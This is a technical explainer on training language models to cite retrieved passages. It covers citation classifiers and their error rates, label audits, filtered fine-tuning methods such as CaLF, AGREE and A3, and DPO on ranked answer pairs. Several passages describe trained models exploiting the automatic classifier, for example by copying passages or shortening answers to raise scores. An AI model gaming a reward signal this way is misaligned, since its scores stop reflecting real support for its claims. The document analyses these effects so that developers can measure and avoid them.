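However, the rule is too strict about partial support. If [2] supports half of sentence 1, the automatic rule gives it 0 because [1] supports the whole sentence. A reader might still find [2] useful, and the annotators who checked ALCE's scores would have counted it, which would raise precision to 4/5.

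Measuring precision takes more checks than measuring recall. A sentence with three citations takes up to seven: one for the joined passages, three for the single passages and three for the pairs left after removing one passage. For a developer scoring 32,000 sentences, the extra checks add noticeably to the compute required.

### What label errors do to the training data

Suppose 60% of a model's sentences are supported, and the classifier accepts 85% of the supported sentences and 20% of the unsupported ones. Out of 100 sentences, it accepts 51 supported ones (85% of 60) and 8 unsupported ones (20% of 40). So 51 of the 59 accepted sentences, or 86%, are supported.

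Suppose the developer keeps only answers in which all three sentences pass. If both support and the classifier's errors are independent from sentence to sentence, 21% of answers pass (0.59³), and in about 65% of those, all three sentences are actually supported (0.86³).

A stricter threshold might accept only 60% of supported sentences and 5% of unsupported ones. The table compares the two thresholds, using the earlier figure of 8,000 sampled answers.

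| | Lenient (85% and 20%) | Strict (60% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences accepted | 59% | 38% |
| Accepted sentences that are sound | 86% | 95% |
| Three-sentence answers that pass | 21% | 5% |
| Passing answers that are entirely sound | 65% | 85% |
| Passing answers out of 8,000 | 1,643 | 439 |
| Of these, entirely sound | 1,061 | 373 |

The strict threshold cuts the number of flawed answers from 582 to 66, but it also discards about two-thirds of the sound ones. The developer would have to sample nearly four times as many answers to get the same number that pass. The extra sampling is often worthwhile, because it takes little compute and the model learns the flaws in the answers it is trained on. When too few answers pass, the developer has to lower the threshold, which Aly and colleagues do automatically until enough pass.

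Changing κ may not produce the strict figures, because most classifiers give few scores between the extremes. The developer may then need to use a different classifier, or add a second one and require both to accept the sentence.

The quality of the starting model matters as much as the threshold. Gao and colleagues had people check answers by Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023, to ELI5, a collection of open-ended questions from Reddit. The cited passages fully supported only 13.4% of the sentences. With the lenient error rates, only 40% of the accepted sentences from such a model would actually be supported, because the classifier would have many more unsupported sentences to wrongly accept.

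Requiring every sentence to pass also favors short answers. At the lenient threshold, a one-sentence answer passes 59% of the time and a six-sentence answer 4%. If the developer instead keeps answers with a high share of supported sentences, longer answers are more likely to be kept, but they will include some sentences that the classifier rejected.

### Why independence is optimistic

The 65% figure assumes that mistakes on different sentences are independent. But sentences in the same answer usually share a subject and often a source. If two sentences put Messi's name where passage [1] has Pelé's, a classifier that misses the swap in one will probably miss it in the other.

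As an extreme case, suppose the classifier accepts every unsupported sentence on a fifth of the questions and none on the rest. Its average false-positive rate is still 20%, but 26% of answers now pass, and only 52% of those that pass are entirely sound, because the classifier accepts nearly every answer to the difficult questions.

Unsupported sentences can also cluster, which has the opposite effect. If most of them are in a few bad answers, the classifier has to make several mistakes to let one of those answers through, and the share of sound answers rises above 65%. A developer can't tell from sentence-level error rates which effect is stronger, and so has to check some whole answers.

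The same error can also recur in several answers to one question, and errors are more common in some kinds of sentence than in others. In human labels that Pham and colleagues examined, 12.2% of authored sentences, which the model mostly wrote in its own words, lacked support, compared with 1.9% of those it copied. The average for all accepted sentences therefore understates how often authored ones lack support.

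Choosing answers by their score makes the errors even more common. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On a small sample from ASQA, this selection raised automatic recall from 75.3 to 83.9, but recall judged by human annotators rose only from 74.7 to 79.3. Almost half of the automatic gain did not appear in the human labels, presumably because the selection also favored answers with sentences that the classifier had wrongly accepted. On ELI5, the human labels showed most of the gain, 8.9 points out of 10.2.

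### How often automatic labels match human ones

The error rates in the example are close to those of ALCE's classifier. Gao and colleagues found that the automatic recall label matched the human label for 85.1% of sentences. It flagged 82.3% of the sentences with insufficient citations, and their figures imply that it accepted about 87% of the supported ones. Precision labels matched 77.6% of the time, and people considered a third of the citations flagged as irrelevant to be useful.

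They also report Cohen's kappa (unrelated to the threshold κ), which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 are conventionally called "substantial" agreement, which may be too reassuring. The lenient classifier in the example would have a kappa of about 0.65, even though a third of the answers it passes contain an unsupported sentence.

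The same classifier can behave very differently on other data. Li and colleagues tested TRUE's T5, without further training, on sets with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The first two percentage columns below come from the error shares they report. The last two apply those rates to the earlier example, where 60% of sentences are supported and errors are independent.

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Accepted sentences that would be sound | Passing three-sentence answers that would be sound |
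|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA | 64% | 2% | 98% | 93% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 59% | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| AttributedQA | 86% | 16% | 89% | 71% |
| Hagrid | 86% | 29% | 82% | 55% |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 69% | 32% | 76% | 44% |
| ExpertQA | 45% | 36% | 66% | 28% |

With the same settings, the T5 is about as strict on AttrEval-GenSearch as the strict classifier in the example, but on Stanford-GenSearch it accepts a larger share of unsupported claims than the lenient one. On ExpertQA, filtering would raise the share of sound sentences only from 60% to 66%. Some of these sets are small. The 2% for LFQA, for example, comes from 84 unsupported claims.

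Training on about 13,000 labeled claims raised the scores of the models Li and colleagues tested by an average of 9 points on datasets like the training data and 4.6 points on others. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained this way reached a macro F1 of only about 80.

More recent evaluations often use a general language model as the judge, as the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) also describes, but these judges still disagree with people. At TREC, where there were three labels, GPT-4o and the annotators chose the same one for 56% of pairs when the annotators worked from scratch. Merging partial and no support into a single label raises agreement to about 74%. GPT-4o was more generous than the annotators, and gave full support to about 27% of the pairs they had rated lower. It sometimes missed the end of a sentence, and it confused related terms such as "police" and "security specialists".

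*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports about 85% accuracy for GPT-4 on AttrEval-GenSearch. But the answers came from Microsoft's Bing, which also ran on GPT-4, and this may have biased the result, according to the paper.

Automatic and human judgments agree much better on averages than on individual labels. Scores from people and GPT-4o put the TREC systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation above 0.79 (1 would be an identical order). ALCE's average recall for ChatGPT on ASQA was within a point of the human figure, although about 15% of its individual labels were wrong. False positives and false negatives partly cancel out when the labels are used to compare systems, but not when they are used to filter training data, because filtering keeps the false positives and discards the false negatives.

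### Auditing the labels

A developer can measure all this by having people label a sample of the sentences that the classifier has already labeled. It is more efficient to sample accepted and rejected sentences separately. Suppose the classifier accepted 59% of all sentences, and annotators read 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones. They find support for 172 of the accepted sentences (86%) and 44 of the rejected ones (22%). The developer then works back to the error rates:

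- Supported sentences overall: 0.59 × 0.86 + 0.41 × 0.22 = 0.60.
- Share of supported sentences accepted: (0.59 × 0.86) / 0.60 = 85%.
- Share of unsupported sentences accepted: (0.59 × 0.14) / 0.40 = 21%.

The margin of error on the 86% is about five percentage points. If the developer only needs to know how clean the filtered data is, the 200 accepted sentences are enough.

The same sample can help set the threshold, since the developer can use the sentence scores to recalculate the error rates for different values of κ. The developer should then check the chosen value on a second sample, because the best threshold on one sample usually does slightly worse on others. If the developer keeps only whole answers that pass, annotators should also read about 100 of those. If 50 are entirely sound when 65 would be expected from independent errors, the errors are probably clustering.

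Annotators need to see the same source text that the classifier saw. Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors and found that 26.8% arose because the annotators had read the whole web page while the model had only an extract. In most of the other cases, the model missed a detail or failed to draw an inference that a person would make. Annotators should also see the original sentence next to any rewritten version, so that they can spot a wrongly replaced pronoun.

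Annotators should not see the classifier's label before choosing their own. At TREC, their exact agreement with GPT-4o rose from 56% to 72% when they saw its label and were asked to correct it. The two groups covered different topics, which may explain part of the increase, but people also tend to leave a plausible label alone.

Human labels need checking as well. Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disagreements without help. For disagreements in the from-scratch group, the new label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the first annotator's 31%. In one case, the annotator had marked "no support" even though the passage and the answer both gave the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19. In another, an annotator accepted a statement about Swift that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already knew it. So when a person and the classifier disagree, a second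 person should read the pair before the developer counts it as a classifier error.

Because the model's answers change with each round of training, the developer should draw a new sample before using the classifier to label the next round.

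## Fine-tuning on answers that pass the classifier

Filtering is the simplest of the three uses. Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the answers the classifier accepts, so the developer can read the data before training the model on it.

Aly and colleagues call their version CaLF, for Citation Learning via Factual Consistency Models. It starts from very little labeled data and repeats the filtering over several rounds. It also uses the classifier to determine which words in an answer should count most in training.

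### How CaLF builds its training set

CaLF needs a language model that already follows instructions, a retriever, a classifier (AlignScore) and four example answers with correct citations. It also needs questions that have no cited answers but come with a list of the facts a good answer should contain. Aly and colleagues used at most 1,000 questions from each dataset, because sampling answers to more would have taken too much compute. The model gets three passages of 100 words for each question. Each round follows these steps:

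1. Sample several answers to each question. In the first round, the prompt includes some of the four examples. In later rounds, the model from the previous round writes the answers without examples. Varied sampling settings make the answers differ from one another.
2. Make two extra versions of each sentence's citations by swapping in other passages, favoring those that the retriever ranks highly. The wording stays the same.
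3. Keep an answer only if its citation recall, citation precision and correctness all exceed a threshold, Θ. Correctness is the share of the listed facts that the answer contains.
4. Start with Θ at 0.9. If fewer than three answers pass, lower it by 0.1 and filter again.
5. Fine-tune the model on the answers that passed, together with the original four.
6. Stop when the share of answers that pass no longer rises, or after eight rounds.

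The swaps in step 2 help with the wrong-bracket error. Suppose an answer correctly says that a statistics foundation counts 767 of Pelé's goals as official, but cites [2], the passage about Gerd Müller. If a swapped version cites [1] instead, the classifier can accept it, and the model then trains on the same sentence with the right citation. But swapping can't correct a wrong name in the sentence, and every extra version adds another chance that the classifier will accept an unsupported sentence.

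The threshold Θ applies to averages over the whole answer. When Θ is 0.9, every sentence in an answer of up to ten sentences must pass. A three-sentence answer with one unsupported sentence has a recall of 0.67, so it can't pass until Θ falls to 0.6. With 1,000 questions, Θ probably stays high most of the time, because three passing answers are enough to stop it from falling. A round can therefore train on very few answers.

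The stopping rule can mislead because the share of answers that pass rises both when the model's citations improve and when the model learns to write the kinds of unsupported sentences that AlignScore accepts. On ASQA, at least, the rule seems to have worked. The citation scores, which came from TRUE's T5 instead of AlignScore, rose mostly in the first three rounds and then leveled off at about the same time as the pass rate.

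### The fact lists are supervision too

Besides the four examples, CaLF relies on fact lists taken from the datasets' reference answers. The filter uses these lists to check whether an answer to each of the 1,000 questions contains what a good answer should. A developer who has only questions and passages can't run this correctness check.

The lists of facts filter out empty answers. A model could answer the question about the most goals in world football with "Several players have scored many goals [1]." The cited passage supports this sentence, so the answer would have perfect citation recall and precision, but it would fail on correctness because it contains none of the listed facts.

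Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, tested the effect of removing such a check. They trained Llama-2-7B on the best of several sampled answers, scoring each for correctness, citation recall and citation precision. When they dropped the correctness score, correctness hardly changed on ASQA (from 40.2 to 39.8) or ELI5 (from 11.9 to 11.2), and citation recall rose slightly on both. On QAMPARI, where each answer is a list of names or things, correctness fell from 17.5 to 12.6. So scoring correctness appears to matter most when a good answer has many parts, since a model can leave some out without making any unsupported claim.

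One of CaLF's experiments also shows that the citation gains don't depend on the fact lists. The Hagrid collection has no such lists, so Aly and colleagues filtered its answers on citations alone. The resulting model scored a citation F1 of 80.0 on ASQA, against 79.5 for a model they trained on ELI5 with the lists. Its correctness was a little lower, 38.6 against 40.0. A developer without fact lists could probably use a simpler safeguard, such as rejecting answers with vacuous sentences.

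### Giving some words more weight

Ordinary fine-tuning treats every token in a training answer alike. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.) For an answer with *T* tokens, the loss that training reduces is

loss = −(1/*T*) × [log *p*(*y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*_T)]

where *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability that the model gives to token *y*ₜ after reading the question, the passages and the answer so far. CaLF multiplies each term by a weight *w*ₜ between 0 and 1:

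weighted loss = −(1/*T*) × [*w*₁ log *p*(*y*₁) + … + *w*_T log *p*(*y*_T)]

The aim is to teach the model facts and citations while changing its general writing style as little as possible. The weights come from Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide the credit for a joint result among players. Here the players are the tokens of one sentence, and the result is AlignScore's probability that the cited passages support that sentence. A token's Shapley value is the change in this probability when the token is revealed, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be revealed.

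Aly and colleagues use the sentence "In the 1968 film Planet of the Apes, Galen was played by Wright King." Suppose that only the two parts of the actor's name can be hidden, and that AlignScore returns 0.2 with both hidden, 0.4 with only "Wright" showing, 0.6 with only "King" showing and 0.9 with both showing. Revealing "King" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.45. Revealing "Wright" adds 0.2 or 0.3, for a value of 0.25. The full calculation also hides the other words, which creates too many combinations to try, so software estimates the result from a sample of them.

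The values then have to be put on a common scale. Together they add up to the change in the sentence's score, so each token in a short sentence tends to get a larger share, and training on the raw values would favor short sentences. CaLF therefore rescales them within each sentence:

*w* = (value − lowest value in the sentence) / (highest value − lowest value)

The table shows this for some tokens, using invented Shapley values. Their order matches the paper, where "Wright" and "King" get more weight than "was" and "of".

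| Token | Shapley value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| King | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Wright | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Galen | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 1968 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| was | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| of | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| [1] | none | 1.00 |
| end of answer | none | 0.02 |

If the model gives "King" and "was" the same probability, "King" contributes twenty times as much to the loss. The citation has no Shapley value because it is not part of the classifier's input, so CaLF gives it a fixed weight of 1. The token that ends the answer has a weight of 0.02, because the models otherwise tended to stop after one short sentence.

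The weights must then be mapped from AlignScore's tokens to the language model's, because the two split words differently. AlignScore treats "King" as one token, but the language model splits it into "K" and "ing", and both pieces get the weight of the whole word. AlignScore splits the name "McDowall" into three tokens, but the language model treats it as one, which gets the average of the three weights.

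The weights may also reduce the harm from false positives. If the first Messi sentence passes the filter, the wrong name has probably still lowered the sentence's score, so the name gets a weight near zero and the model learns little from it. But a classifier that ignores names would also give low weights to correct ones, and the model would get less practice at copying names accurately. Aly and colleagues report no test of either effect.

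### What CaLF gained

Aly and colleagues tested CaLF on three models with seven billion parameters each. They compared it with prompting the same models with examples that included citations, and with ordinary fine-tuning on the four examples. The table gives citation F1, averaged over three runs.

| Model | ASQA, prompted | ASQA, four examples | ASQA, CaLF | ELI5, prompted | ELI5, four examples | ELI5, CaLF |
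|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 49.9 | 55.0 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 48.7 | 66.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 22.3 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 19.5 | 49.9 | 66.0 |
| MistralOrca-7B | 55.6 | 62.6 | 81.5 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 73.1 |

On average, CaLF scored 34.1 points higher than prompting and 15.5 points higher than fine-tuning on four examples. The standard deviation of CaLF's results across runs was about two to six points, so the gains are too large to be chance. The 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored 73.1 and 71.9 on ASQA, and 50.5 and 46.9 on ELI5. CaLF beat both in every case except with Llama on ASQA.

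Correctness changed much less. Compared with prompting, MistralOrca's score rose from 40.2 to 41.7 on ASQA but fell from 20.8 to 18.4 on ELI5.

All three models date from 2023, and much of the improvement came from learning to use citations at all. When Aly and colleagues prompted MistralOrca for citations on ASQA without an example, it scored 5.7. Fine-tuning on four examples from ELI5 raised the score to 71.7, and CaLF, starting from ELI5, raised it to 79.5. The four examples account for about nine-tenths of the rise. Newer models can usually write bracketed citations already, so a developer in 2026 should probably expect a gain closer to the eight points CaLF added over four-example fine-tuning than to the average of 34.

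### Transfer to other datasets

Users often ask different kinds of questions from the ones a developer has for training. Aly and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, this time with a single run of each. ASQA and Hagrid draw on Wikipedia, while ELI5 has open-ended questions and passages from the wider web.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary fine-tuning | CaLF |
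|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ELI5 | ASQA | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| MistralOrca-7B | ELI5 | ASQA | 71.7 | 79.5 |
| MistralOrca-7B | Hagrid | ASQA | 51.3 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASQA | ELI5 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| MistralOrca-7B | ASQA | ELI5 | 40.4 | 57.3 |
| MistralOrca-7B | Hagrid | ELI5 | 32.3 | 54.6 |

CaLF did better in every case, but its training transferred much better from ELI5 to ASQA than the reverse. Training on ELI5 worked almost as well for ASQA as training on ASQA itself. Training on ASQA instead of ELI5 lowered ELI5 scores by about 12 points for MistralOrca and about 30 for Llama. This suggests that developers who can choose should collect training questions from the harder, messier source, which here is ELI5.

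The Hagrid rows are perhaps the best evidence for filtering. For ordinary fine-tuning, Aly and colleagues used all 335 Hagrid answers that people had judged to be informative and supported. CaLF started from only four of these, without fact lists, and trained on many filtered answers. It scored 80.0 on ASQA, against 51.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the Hagrid answers came from GPT-4, and the model may have learned less from another model's writing than from its own.

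### Which part of the method helps

To separate the effects of filtering and weighting, Aly and colleagues first fine-tuned MistralOrca on the four examples, then added the filtered answers, and finally the weighted loss.

| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples | 57.5 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 51.0 |
| With filtered answers | 75.8 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 57.2 |
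| With filtered answers and weighted loss | 84.1 | 83.8 | 72.1 | 66.6 |

On ASQA, the filtered answers raised recall by 18.3 points and the weighted loss added a further 8.3. On ELI5, the filtered answers raised it by 4.2 points and the weighted loss added 10.6. These figures come from one run, so the exact split is uncertain. The weighted loss was not tested without the filtered answers, so it is unclear whether it helps by itself.

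Filtering alone sometimes made answers less complete. For Mistral-Instruct on ASQA, the share of expected facts that were both in the answer and supported by the passages fell from 28.3 to 24.1 when the filtered answers were added, despite the correctness check. With the weights, it rose to 29.6. This may be because the weights make training concentrate on names and dates, the facts this measure counts.

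CaLF took 13 hours and 51 minutes on a single A100 GPU, while fine-tuning on the four examples took 1 hour and 2 minutes. Sampling answers took up most of the extra time, since the classifier is small. The finished model needs no more compute to run than any other fine-tuned model of its size.

### Attaching citations to finished answers

In CaLF, the model proposes citations and the classifier only accepts or rejects them. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes AGREE, a method in which the classifier chooses the citations itself. AGREE needs only questions, not example answers or fact lists. The researchers used 4,500 questions from three datasets that cover factual questions, multi-step reasoning and fact-checking.

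For each question, the model reads five passages and writes four answers without citations. TRUE's T5 then scores every sentence against each passage. If the best score is above 0.7, the sentence gets a citation to the passage with that score. If no passage scores above 0.5, the sentence goes on a list of unsupported sentences. The method keeps the answer with the highest average support and trains the model to write that answer, with its citations, followed by the list.

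One of the questions is whether Robert Wadlow could have seen the bald spot on Frankenstein's monster from above. The training answer says that he could. It cites one passage for the monster's bald head and another for the height of John Bloom, who played the monster and was 7 feet 4 inches tall. It also says that Wadlow was 8 feet 11 inches tall, which is true but isn't in any of the passages, so that sentence goes on the list. The opening "yes" has no citation and isn't on the list, so it presumably scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

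This method labels text as supported or unsupported instead of deleting it, so the model still sees the unsupported sentences in training. After training, when the model lists a sentence as unsupported, the system can search for passages about that sentence and have the model answer again. Self-RAG, another system from 2023, similarly inserts comments on the text as special tokens, but its training labels come from GPT-4.

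The table gives AGREE's citation recall with text-bison-001, a Google model from 2023. The prompted model saw a few cited examples.

| Test set | Prompted | AGREE | AGREE with further searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52.1 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA | 13.6 | 33.4 | 39.2 |
| ASQA | 47.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| QAMPARI | 22.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Customer support | 30.2 | 55.8 | 57.2 |

AGREE's training included no questions from the last three sets, so the skill carried over to new kinds of questions. A mixture of training questions seems to help. When Ye and colleagues trained only on Natural Questions, recall on QAMPARI was 43.7 instead of 60.1, though having fewer training questions may explain part of the difference.

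These gains are probably overstated, because the same T5 model chose the citations and scored the results. As with CaLF, some of the improvement also came from format, because the prompted models sometimes put citations after the full stop, contrary to their instructions.

Scoring five passages separately also makes false positives more likely. If each passage has the earlier false-positive rate of 20% and errors are independent, an unsupported sentence has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing for at least one of them. The stricter cutoff of 0.7 should lower that chance. AGREE also gives each sentence at most one citation, so it can't teach a model to combine passages, which the claim about George Harrison's age may require.

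### Building questions from passages

*A3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with passages and has GPT-4 write questions that the passages answer, whereas the other methods start with questions and rely on the retriever to find useful passages. For half of the examples, GPT-4 summarizes a single passage and then writes a question for the summary, which is easier than answering a given question. For the other half, it gets several related passages and writes questions that connect them. For instance, one passage gives Somerset Maugham's date of birth and another gives the publication date of *The Moon and Sixpence*. The question is how old he was when he published the novel, and the answer, about 45, cites both passages.

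TRUE's T5 then checks the citations, and the developer discards every example with a citation F1 below 0.9. Of 31,823 examples, 13,225 (42%) remained. The developer then adds unrelated passages to each remaining example, shuffles all the passages and renumbers the citations, so that the model learns to ignore irrelevant search results. Wang and colleagues also tried scientific papers as a source, using a different model to write the examples. Only 1,275 of 19,924 examples (6%) passed the filter, so developers working with technical text may have to generate far more examples than they need for the final dataset.

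Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the Wikipedia examples gave a citation recall of 80.0 and a precision of 79.8 on ASQA, while fine-tuning it on Hagrid instead gave only 49.7 and 50.3. The model trained on the Wikipedia examples scored about half as high on ELI5, with a recall of 40.4 and a precision of 40.2. These results are from before A3's second stage, which trains on pairs of answers.

Wang and colleagues varied several parts of the procedure:

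- **Threshold.** They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and only a high one gave better results than no filter at all.
- **Amount of data.** Beyond about 5,000 examples, more data helped very little.
- **Distractors.** Adding papers from the same narrow subfield as distractors lowered citation recall from 81.5 to 77.2, compared with papers from the same broad field. Some of these close distractors may have supported the answer as well, in which case the training data taught the model to leave out valid citations.
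- **The writer.** In an early experiment, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the author of the examples raised recall from 46.5 to 62.6.

Even the strict filter left many errors. Three students read 100 examples from the dataset and found the evidence sufficient for 78 of them, with a margin of error of about eight points. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that 65% to 85% of passing answers were entirely sound. As with AGREE, the T5 did both the filtering and the scoring, so the reported scores would miss many errors of this kind.

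The models' answers were also less correct than those of larger models, scoring 31.3 on ASQA against 41.3 for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that model size caused the gap, but it can't be the whole explanation, because MistralOrca, with only seven billion parameters, scored 40.2 in Aly's tests before any further training. A3's filter doesn't check whether answers are correct, which may be part of the reason.

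*Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) avoids the citation filter almost entirely. A 27-billion-parameter model answers each question from a single passage that is known to be relevant. A program then mixes this passage with two to five misleading ones and adds the passage's new number to the answer as a citation. The citation is therefore correct as long as the answer is faithful to the passage. In an audit of the 40,000 examples, 95.2% of the answers were faithful, and only 3 of 30,903 had the wrong citation. The limitation is that every answer cites exactly one passage.

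### Filtering or reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues compared filtering with reinforcement learning, using the same scores for both. They first trained Llama-2-7B on ChatGPT answers that included citations. They then fine-tuned one version on the best of its own sampled answers, trained another with reinforcement learning, and applied both methods in turn to a third.

| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
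|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers only | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 76.3 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Then the best sampled answers | 76.7 | 74.4 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Then both | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

Filtering gave the larger gain, especially on ELI5, and doing both gave the largest. The results on QAMPARI were mixed. TRUE's T5 again produced both the training scores and the test scores.

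Part of the success came from how they selected answers. They built each answer sentence by sentence, keeping the best eight of 16 candidates at each step, rather than sampling 16 complete answers and keeping the best. On ELI5, this raised citation recall to 58.8, compared with 54.1 for choosing among complete answers. This is probably because one bad sentence often spoils a complete answer, whereas step-by-step selection can drop that sentence and keep the rest.

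Filtering is a better choice than reinforcement learning when the model doesn't yet cite reliably, because the model needs good examples more than fine adjustments. It is also safer when the developer doubts the classifier, because the developer can audit 200 accepted sentences and stop before training if too many are unsupported. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, so no single audit covers them.

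Filtering also puts less pressure on the model to exploit the classifier. Pham and colleagues found that both reinforcement learning and training on ranked pairs pushed models towards copying sentences from the passages. Filtering also favours copying, because copied sentences are more often supported and so pass more often, but the effect is weaker. Suppose 30% of a model's sentences are copied. With the shares of unsupported sentences given earlier (1.9% of copied and 12.2% of authored sentences) and the lenient classifier, about 32% of the accepted sentences would be copied. If the model reproduced the accepted share in each round, the share would reach about 45% after eight rounds. A developer who filters only once or twice is unlikely to see much more copying, but should still measure it after each round.

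### What filtering cannot teach

A filter can only select from answers the model already writes. If we sample eight answers per question, at least one will almost certainly be good when the model answers well half the time, but the chance is only 8% when it does so 1% of the time. The hardest questions therefore mostly drop out of the training data, and the model gets more practice at what it can already do. A stronger model can write the answers instead, as in A3. Ye and colleagues raised Llama-2-13B's citation recall on ASQA from 50.2 to 58.5 by training it on text-bison's answers instead of its own.

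The model also learns nothing from the answers that the filter discards. It sees the right name beside Pelé's total, but never the wrong name marked as wrong. *FineRef* (2026) tries to fix this within supervised training by using examples that contain a first attempt, a comment on its citation errors and a corrected version. The errors include citations that don't match the claim and irrelevant ones. Reinforcement learning follows the supervised training.

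Filters of this kind don't teach a model to decline when none of the passages answers the question. The best reply is then to say so, but that sentence has no citation and would fail CaLF's filter, a problem Aly and colleagues leave to future work. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, about 20% of the training examples have only misleading passages, and the correct output is to decline. An automatic judge marked 20.4% of these labels as wrong, but it did even worse on a control set, so most of the apparent errors were the judge's own. Removing the examples it marked would have discarded hundreds of good ones.

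Reading errors may be the hardest to remove. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 answers from their best model, which was trained with both methods, and their percentages imply 19 citation errors. In twelve of these, the model had misread the passages, usually by distorting a fact from a single passage. Six others were unnecessary citations, and one was a mixed-up passage number.

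## Training on pairs of answers ranked by the classifier

Training on ranked pairs also uses the answers that a filter would discard. The classifier scores several answers to the same question, and the developer pairs a better-supported answer (chosen) with a less-supported one (rejected). Training then makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the two differ only in naming Pelé or Messi as the record holder, most of the training signal applies to the name.

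### Direct preference optimization

The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a chosen answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l to the same question and passages, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [(log *p*(*y*_w) − log *p*_ref(*y*_w)) − (log *p*(*y*_l) − log *p*_ref(*y*_l))])

Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole answer, and *p*_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

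Suppose β is 0.1 and the frozen copy gives the chosen answer a log probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. The table shows the loss at the start and at two possible later points.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Value in square brackets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −39 | −43 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Both down | −42 | −48 | 8 | 0.37 |

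The last row has the lowest loss, even though the chosen answer is about one-seventh as likely as it was at the start. The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's probability has changed relative to the rejected answer's, so a developer should also track the chosen answer's own probability during training.

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or new answers generated during training, so the developer can audit the data before training starts, as with filtering.

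### An early case

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used DPO to train models on pairs of answers ranked by automatic fact-checking scores. The models answered from memory, without passages or citations. GPT-3.5 split each answer into claims, and a small Llama model checked each claim against a Wikipedia article. The answer's score was the share of claims that the article supported.

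The training data came from ten sampled biographies of each of 296 people and six sampled answers to each of 900 medical questions. Tian and colleagues compared every pair of samples for the same prompt, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, and dropped ties. This gave at most 13,320 biography pairs and 13,500 medical pairs. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer before and after DPO.

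| Model and task | Correct, before | Correct, after | Incorrect, before | Incorrect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B, biographies | 13.8 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama-1-7B, medical | 10.8 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, biographies | 12.2 | 17.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 11.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 3.5 |

Errors fell without any loss of correct facts, so the models didn't improve their scores simply by saying less. Human fact-checkers found that the accuracy of Llama-1's biographies rose by 26 points, close to the 25-point rise in the automatic score. For the medical answers, they found a gain of 18 points, compared with 27 in the automatic score.

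The writing changed too. GPT-4 rated the trained Llama-1 model as less conversational on 31 of 40 questions, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

### Choosing the pairs

Tian and colleagues required no minimum gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair. *FLAME* (2024) did the same with ten biographies per person, using all 45 possible pairs except ties. This produces plenty of data, but a noisy classifier often misorders answers with similar scores.

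The lenient classifier from the earlier example accepts 85% of supported sentences and 20% of unsupported ones. If its errors are independent, a three-sentence answer with one unsupported sentence gets the same score as a fully supported one 31% of the time. In 14% of the remaining cases, the classifier prefers the worse answer. Requiring the scores to differ by at least two accepted sentences cuts this error rate to 7%, but keeps only 16% of such pairs instead of 69%. The stricter rule is probably worth the extra sampling, because a pair in the wrong order trains the model away from the better answer as well as towards the worse one.

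Ideally, both answers in a pair come from the model being trained. Their style is then similar, so the model can't lower the loss just by imitating another model's style. As with filtering, the drawback is that the model must already write some good answers.

Scoring answers by the share of sentences that are supported can favor shorter answers. A two-sentence answer with full support scores 1.0, while a five-sentence answer with four supported sentences scores 0.8, though it gives the reader twice as many supported sentences. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that DPO exploits this pattern and produces much shorter answers. Pairing answers of similar length addresses the problem. The study sampled ten answers for each prompt, and only 3,700 pairs met all the conditions.

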